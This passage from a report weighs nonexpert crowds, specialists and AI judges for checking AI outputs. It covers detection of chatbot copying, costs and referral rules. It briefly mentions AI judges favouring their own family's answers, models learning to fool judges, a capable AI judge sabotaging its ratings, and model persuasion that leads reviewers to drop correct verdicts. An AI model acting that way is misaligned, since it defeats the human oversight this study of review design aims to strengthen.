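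Estimates conflict on how many respondents are fully automated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of 13 survey companies. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. An organiser should measure the rate in its own crowd before relying on either estimate.

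### Why good scores can hide copying

Using a chatbot may improve a reviewer's track record. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 AI models, 165 crowdworkers and three doctoral students classify political texts using the same written rules. The models generally agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did, so a crowdworker who secretly copied a good model would have looked unusually careful.

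When reviewers copy the same chatbot, each can become more accurate while their combined verdict becomes less accurate. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If all three start copying a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, each reviewer's score will rise by five points, but the majority verdict will be right only 85% of the time. The organisation will then be paying three people for an opinion it could have got from the chatbot. If the chatbot resembles the model under review, it may also miss the errors that the organisation hired people to find.

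Detectors of AI-written prose are little help, because a reviewer's verdict may be a single click. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for chatbot use doesn't cover.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the workers' verdicts. It adapts peer prediction to account for workers who copy from a chatbot.

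1. The organiser asks a popular chatbot to judge the same outputs as the reviewers.
2. It groups the outputs by the chatbot's verdict, so that one group contains everything the chatbot accepted.
3. Within each group, it measures how often Anna's verdict matches Ben's on the same output, then subtracts how often her verdict on one output matches his on a different one.

Suppose one in five of the outputs that the chatbot accepted is wrong, and Anna and Ben each judge 80% of them correctly, with unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 68% of the outputs. Their verdicts on two different outputs will match 56% of the time, so Anna scores the difference, 0.12. If she copies the chatbot, she accepts every output. Her verdicts then match Ben's 68% of the time whether or not they concern the same output, so she scores zero. Someone who answers at random also scores zero.

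The researchers tested the method by adding simulated cheats to real human labels. It performed more reliably than the other methods they compared on crowds that mixed honest and dishonest workers. It is suited to catching people who simply copy some or all of their answers. Someone who forms a judgment and then decides when to replace it is much harder to detect without questions whose answers the organiser already knows. The method also depends on the organiser's chatbot making similar mistakes to the chatbot that reviewers use.

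A simpler check is to include known-answer items that popular chatbots get wrong. One mistake on these doesn't prove copying, because the items may be hard for people too. But if a reviewer keeps giving the chatbot's wrong answers while doing well on other items, copying is a likely explanation.

### Preventing copying without punishing honest reviewers

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may work where most participants are honest. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked, compared with four of the 50 they hadn't, though this difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste worked less well on Mechanical Turk, where an estimated 27% or more of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

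Recording when people paste text or switch windows gives better evidence, if they have agreed to it. Speed is a less reliable clue. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about crowdsourced writing. Of the 100 with experience of it, 44 had seen chatbot text in their data, and 28 of those 44 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could also be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users finish early. Very fast work is better evidence that someone isn't reading than that they are using a chatbot.

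When cheating is rare, many of a good detector's flags will be wrong. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's detector for open-ended answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest ones, and that 98.7% of its flags were right in testing. The second figure depends on how common cheating was in the test. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve a chatbot and the detector finds 90% of them, it will flag 90 assisted submissions and 59 honest ones, so about four in ten flags will be wrong.

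An organiser should therefore look for repeated signs from the same person before acting. This should work well if a few people do most of the copying. In Sehgal's data, removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, but an organiser would have to identify them first.

### Recognised tests, tired reviewers and departures

Reviewers who recognise test items can keep excellent track records while skimming everything else. Comparing scores on old and new test items will reveal leaked answers, but it won't catch reviewers who recognise tests by their style. To catch them, the organiser needs specialists to check randomly chosen live outputs after the reviewers have finished. If a reviewer judges 90% of test items correctly but only 75% of the randomly checked outputs, and the two sets are equally hard, the reviewer is probably treating them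 differently. Spending much longer on test items than on live outputs is another sign.

Tiredness is harder to notice, because much of it may come from work reviewers do for other organisers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which 40% had completed at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. A reviewer may already have spent hours on a screen before starting the organiser's first task of the day. Nakamura and colleagues limited their crowdworkers to 20 texts each to reduce fatigue, but they didn't test whether longer sessions produced worse work.

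Tired people don't necessarily turn to chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found no link between how many studies people completed in a day and how often they used ChatGPT to complete them. Xu and Malkin found no more chatbot use in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one. Neither paper measured whether accuracy fell, which is the organiser's main concern.

An organiser can measure this by spreading known-answer items evenly through each session and comparing early and late scores. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 scored items from each period, so the organiser should pool results across reviewers. Thirty reviewers who each judge ten early and ten late items would provide enough. The organiser should compare catch rates as well as accuracy, because a tired reviewer may accept everything, which lowers accuracy only slightly when most of the model's outputs are correct.

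A crowd can become less accurate when good reviewers leave, even if nobody's work gets worse. Suppose five reviewers are 85% accurate and five are 75% accurate. If three of the better ones leave and newcomers with 70% accuracy replace them, the average falls from 80% to 75.5%. The organiser should track each person's scores separately and ask good reviewers why they are leaving, rather than retrain those who stayed.

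### Pay and working conditions

How an organisation pays reviewers can cause careless work. If it pays £2 per output, a reviewer who takes ten minutes on each earns £12 an hour, and one who skims each in four minutes earns £30. If flagging an output means writing an unpaid explanation, reviewers have a reason to accept doubtful outputs. Paying for time, including time spent on explanations and training, removes both incentives, but the organisation then needs to include items with known answers to check that reviewers use the time well.

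Higher pay alone may not be enough to keep a crowd reliable. Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot use was more common in better-paid submissions, even after adjusting for their length. This doesn't prove that good pay encourages cheating, since better-paid studies may ask for harder work. Wen's reviewers earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. In Hackenburg's experiment, the tournament's best persuaders earned twice the hourly rate of ordinary crowdworkers and did better, but they had also been selected and had more practice, so we can't tell how much the higher pay helped.

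Fair and consistent treatment probably matters too, especially for keeping reviewers. Among the researchers in Velutharambath's survey who had seen chatbot text, 39% rejected the work and 30% took no action. Rejecting work on weak evidence may drive away honest reviewers. On Prolific, the more common problem seems to be ignoring clear evidence, which rewards dishonest reviewers. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions explicitly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all 60.

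Unclear instructions can also make careful reviewers look unreliable. On one of Nakamura and colleagues' classification tasks, the three doctoral students' agreement was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After the researchers rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement rose to 0.64. Dismissing the students would have lost careful people and left the faulty rules in place. Before blaming reviewers, an organiser should have two specialists apply the instructions separately and see whether they agree.

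### Signals to monitor

Most of these signals can have more than one cause, so the organiser should confirm the likely one before it removes anybody.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more outputs, but specialists' random checks find as many errors as before | The model's errors have become harder to notice | Build new items from the current model's errors and score everyone again |
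| Reviewers drop correct verdicts after talking to the model | Persuasion | Shorten the model's messages or remove the conversation |
| Several reviewers repeat a popular chatbot's mistakes | Copying | Add items that chatbots get wrong, and look for repeated signs from each person |
| A reviewer does much better on test items than on randomly checked live work | The reviewer recognises the tests | Replace the items and rely more on random checks |
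| Catch rates fall towards the end of sessions | Tiredness | Shorten sessions and pay for breaks |
| The crowd's average falls while individual scores stay the same | Good reviewers are leaving | Ask them why, and improve pay or conditions |
| Careful reviewers disagree about the same kind of output | Unclear instructions | Rewrite the instructions and test them on specialists |

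## Costs, referral to specialists, and AI judges

Nonexperts usually earn less per hour than specialists, but they can cost more per checked output because they often take longer and each output usually needs several of them. They also compete with AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. Hiring nonexperts is worth the money only if they find errors that an AI judge misses, and find them more cheaply than a specialist would.

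### What one judgment costs

The skin-lesion contest offered $125 a day in prizes for two weeks and collected more than 143,000 judgments, at about 1.2 cents each. Only a quarter of the judgments were on test images, and the prizes came to about $1.16 per test image. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the app. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per researched answer, over 1,400 times as much per judgment. Each answer took about 20 minutes, so the pay was roughly $50 an hour, whereas judging a picture took seconds.

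Some companies advertise lower rates than that for professionals. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the hourly rates that companies advertise for AI training work. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median rate varied widely between companies, even within one field.

| Field | Lowest company median | Highest company median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
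| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

These are advertised rates, not earnings, and companies that hire in different countries pay differently. But even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance together ranged from $24 to $300. Rare specialists can cost more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of labelling by an oncologist at up to $500 an hour.

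Mercor, which recruits AI trainers, reports in *AI Trainer Salary* that they earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026. This is a rough guide to the pay of general reviewers, but the average includes specialists, so people without credentials probably earn less.

Suppose a lawyer paid $141 an hour takes ten minutes to check an AI answer, at a cost of $23.50. A nonexpert paid $31 an hour who takes twenty minutes costs $10.33, but three of them cost $31, more than the lawyer. If the organiser can rewrite the question so that a nonexpert needs only two minutes, five reviewers cost about $5. The savings therefore come mostly from making the question quicker to answer rather than from the lower hourly rate.

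### What AI developers buy

AI developers now spend heavily on people with credentials. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI labs improve their models. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). These workers include cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers and doctors.

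PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120. It adds that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, so an organiser who recruits there can no longer assume that everyone lacks credentials.

Many of these professionals grade models' answers (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). Others write the rubrics that developers use to train and score models (EconoTimes, *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, 2026). A rubric, like those OpenAI builds from its physicians' comments, lets each hour of a specialist's work cover more answers, because an AI judge can apply it to thousands of them. This leaves less work for low-paid people who would otherwise apply the rubrics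 by hand.

Mercor advertises for people with subject expertise, at rates that ranged in January from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Fortune, 2026). This is only weak evidence against choosing people by track record, because developers may find credentials easier to check than skill, and they often need people who can write a correct answer as well as recognise one. EconoTimes cautions that the adverts can't establish how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors get paid hours.

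### The crowd as a filter

A crowd that shouldn't overrule a model can still choose which outputs specialists read, as the single reviewer in the first example could. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the crowd's combined verdict flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the correct ones. That is 30 wrong outputs and about 142 correct ones. Specialists then read about 172 outputs instead of 1,000, and 20 errors go unnoticed.

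About one in six of the flagged outputs is wrong, compared with one in 20 of all outputs. If specialists judge the flagged outputs correctly, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. If the organisation instead obeyed the crowd and reversed every flagged verdict, accuracy would fall to 84%.

The same crowd is much more useful with a poor model than with a good one.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Outputs flagged | Real errors among them | Errors missed | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy if the crowd overrules it | Accuracy if specialists check the flags |
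|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 300 | 200 | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| 200 | 240 | 120 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 50 | 172 | 30 | 20 | 95% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 154 | 6 | 4 | 99% | 85% | 99.6% |

Overruling the model whenever the crowd flags an output helps only when the model is wrong more than 20% of the time, because this crowd's catch rate is four times its false-alarm rate. At the 1% error rate in the table, specialists have to read about 26 flagged outputs to find one error, compared with 100 outputs chosen at random. But they may stop taking the crowd's flags seriously when nearly all of them are false.

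### When specialists should skip the crowd

The organisation could also spend the crowd's wages on more specialist time, and have specialists read outputs at random. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *c* the crowd's catch rate, *f* its false-alarm rate, and *k* the crowd's cost per output divided by the specialist's. If the crowd flags a share *F* of the outputs, the whole arrangement costs as much as having specialists read a share *k* + *F* of them at random. Random reading would find that same share of the errors, while the crowd finds a share *c*. The crowd therefore finds more errors for the money only if *c* is greater than *k* + *F*, which simplifies to

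*k* < *p*(*c* − *f*).

In the example, *p*(*c* − *f*) is 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43, so the crowd must cost less than about 43% of what a specialist costs to read the same output.

Suppose a doctor on $180 an hour needs ten minutes per output, which costs $30. If the crowd costs $3 per output, the crowd and the doctor together cost about $8,200 and find 30 errors. For the same money, the doctor reading outputs at random would find about 14. If the crowd costs $17.50 per output, the price of one of Recchia's researched answers, the total rises to about $22,700. That would pay the doctor to read 756 outputs at random and find about 38 errors, so the organisation would do better without the crowd.

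The best policy also depends on how much harm a missed error does. With the $3 crowd, the filter is the cheapest policy if each missed error costs between about $270 and $1,090. Below that range, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the doctor should read everything, because the crowd lets 20 errors through. A wrong dose could easily do more than $1,090 of harm, while a wrong opening time in a travel guide would probably do less than $270.

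This calculation assumes that the organisation can buy as much of the doctor's time as it wants. If only 172 readings are available at any price, it still makes sense to use them on the items the crowd flagged, since 172 random readings would find about nine errors instead of 30.

### What to send to a specialist

An organiser with limited specialist time can multiply each output's estimated probability of error by the harm an error would do, then refer outputs from the highest result down until the time runs out. A doubtful answer about a child's medicine should come before a slightly more doubtful answer about sunscreen. The organiser should treat "can't tell" as a reason to refer an output, never as an acceptance. Specialists should also check a random sample of the outputs the crowd accepted, since about 2% of these are wrong in the example.

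Disagreement is another reason to refer an output to a specialist, but it often means that the question is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their 13 AI models on a scale from 0 (all gave the same label) to 0.5 (an even split). On the tasks that people labelled more consistently, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three doctoral students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they didn't. Crowdworkers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the students.

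Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree and using those texts to improve the instructions. If clearer instructions don't settle a case, a specialist's verdict may be only one of several reasonable opinions. The organiser could ask a second specialist or report the output as disputed.

### How crowds compare with AI judges

Nakamura's comparison, which used tasks from 14 political science papers, is the most direct evidence that unselected crowds are less reliable than current models. All but the oldest model agreed with the students more than the crowd did, both on the seven tasks that the students labelled more consistently and on the other seven. On the more consistent tasks, the students' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.61, and these models' agreement with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64.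 On the other tasks, the students' own agreement averaged only 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Kumar and colleagues also found, in their study of empathy, that models came closer to the experts than crowdworkers did.

The students were the researchers themselves. Nobody knows the true answers, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The researchers didn't choose crowdworkers by track record, and half of the texts each worker labelled were those that models disagreed about most. Workers chosen by track record and voting together would probably have done better, but the experiment shows the result they would have to beat.

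In medicine, AI judges have come close to physicians at grading short answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine AI judges graded five models' answers to 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694. Individual physicians, each compared with the consensus of the others, reached 0.709.

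Four of the five AI judges that graded their own answers were more generous to them than models from other families were. An organiser should therefore choose a judge from a different developer than the model under review. The physicians could decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise, and did so more often on hard questions, so an organiser can use their refusals to decide what to refer to a specialist. Seven of the nine AI judges declined no more than 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did, so their refusals are little help in deciding what to refer.

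*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Medical experts accepted 220 of 743 answers to open-ended exam questions, while the AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270. Their agreement was 0.649. These figures imply that the judge rejected about 84% of the answers that experts rejected and about 15% of those they accepted.

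A senior physician examined 74 of the disagreements. The judge tended to check for overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in the rest of the response. A response could name the right disease, add a false statement about it and still pass. This is a serious weakness when judging long medical advice, which contains much more than one answer and usually has no reference answer.

### What is left for the crowd after an AI judge

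If an AI judge reached those rates on the earlier 1,000 outputs, it would leave few errors for a crowd to find. The table assumes that the crowd costs $3 per output, the doctor $30 and the judge almost nothing. It also assumes that the crowd's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

| How the organisation chooses what the doctor reads | Outputs read | Errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
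| The doctor reads everything | 1,000 | 50 | $600 |
| The crowd flags outputs | 172 | 30 | $270 |
| The AI judge flags outputs | 184 | 42 | $130 |
| The crowd also checks what the judge accepted | 126 more | 5 more | $1,300 for each extra error |

Finding an error costs $270 when the crowd works alone and $1,300 when it checks outputs after the AI judge has screened them. The crowd is just as accurate in both cases, but the judge has already removed most of the errors, so the crowd has to read about 815 outputs to find five errors. Having a doctor read those outputs at random would cost about $3,100 per error, so the crowd is still cheaper. That advantage could disappear if the crowd tends to miss the same errors as the judge.

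The judge's rates on live work will differ from its rates on exam answers, so specialists have to check the judge too. Unell and colleagues developed a way to check judges with fewer specialist labels.

1. The AI judge and several other models score all the outputs, and the organiser measures how well the judge agrees with the other models.
2. Software draws 20 random sets of outputs, each as large as the specialists have time for.
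3. It keeps the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement over all the outputs.
4. Specialists score only that set, and the organiser measures how well the judge agrees with them.

Having people label a set of items that is typical of agreement between models, instead of a random set, reduced the average error in estimating the AI judge's reliability by 18.7%. It also needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same precision, and saved $1,041.67 in one medical example. The method works only if sets that are typical of agreement between models are also typical of agreement between the judge and people. It measures only the judge's overall reliability, so the organiser still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

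### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

An organiser can use an AI judge for most cases and send people only those where its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers, treating verdicts from high-quality human raters as correct.

1. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker listed the claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict.
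2. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times and took its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.
3. If confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of several Prolific workers.

The rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people.

| Method | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual workers | 75.1% |
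| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided workers on the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with workers who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The workers were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences that were hard for the AI. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, majorities of unaided workers 71.3%, and majorities of workers who saw the quotations 84.5%. The AI's stated confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and the workers' accuracy fell less than the AI's on hard sentences. Referring hard sentences to workers helps only if both conditions hold. Shi and colleagues tried similar rules on a broader set of tasks and found no gain on average.

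A list of search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. The over-reliance described earlier occurred even though the researchers warned workers in several places that the AI's summary could mislead them.

The published figures imply that the combined method got about 167 sentences wrong, and that the AI was confident about roughly 125 of them. Better reviewers couldn't have corrected those 125, because the rule never sent them to a person. An organiser who uses AI confidence to decide which outputs people check should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

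Workers who saw the quotations were slower, judging about 15 sentences an hour compared with 25 for unaided workers in the first round, but they needed less time for each correct verdict they added. With five or six verdicts per sentence, they would take about 100 hours to judge the 280 sentences and would get about 69 more right than the AI alone, or roughly an hour and a half of work for each additional correct verdict. Unaided workers would take about 60 hours and get only 31 more right than the AI, or about two hours for each.

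These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from among the values that worked best on the same sentences. But they had screened the workers for general competence rather than accuracy at fact-checking, so a crowd chosen by track record might add more. When the workers had more practice and saw nothing from the AI, the combined method reached 90.3%.

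### Whether the people need to be nonexperts

Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. People and models have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool an AI judge may not be able to fool a person. A capable AI judge might also sabotage its ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. People also remain the source of information about what people want, especially in new situations.

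Even if a model became good enough to predict what a panel of people would decide, an organisation would still need verdicts from real panels to check the predictions, and it would need new verdicts as people's views changed.

These are good arguments for human review, but most of them apply equally to specialists. A doctor's mistakes also differ from a model's, and a doctor is more likely to notice an omission. Accountability is a clearer reason to prefer specialists. A doctor who approves a dangerous dose can lose a licence. An online worker paid a few dollars can't reasonably answer for a patient's injury, so the organisation that relied on the worker would have to.

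Organisations should select specialists by their scores too, because a credential isn't enough. The clinicians who tested questions for *FindTheFlaws* matched the official answers only a little more than half the time. Nonexperts' only advantages over specialists who have passed the same test are that they charge less and there are more of them. These advantages matter for questions that a person can settle in a minute or two from a supplied text or picture. They mostly disappear when each answer takes 20 minutes of research, because a specialist may then cost less and will usually know more.
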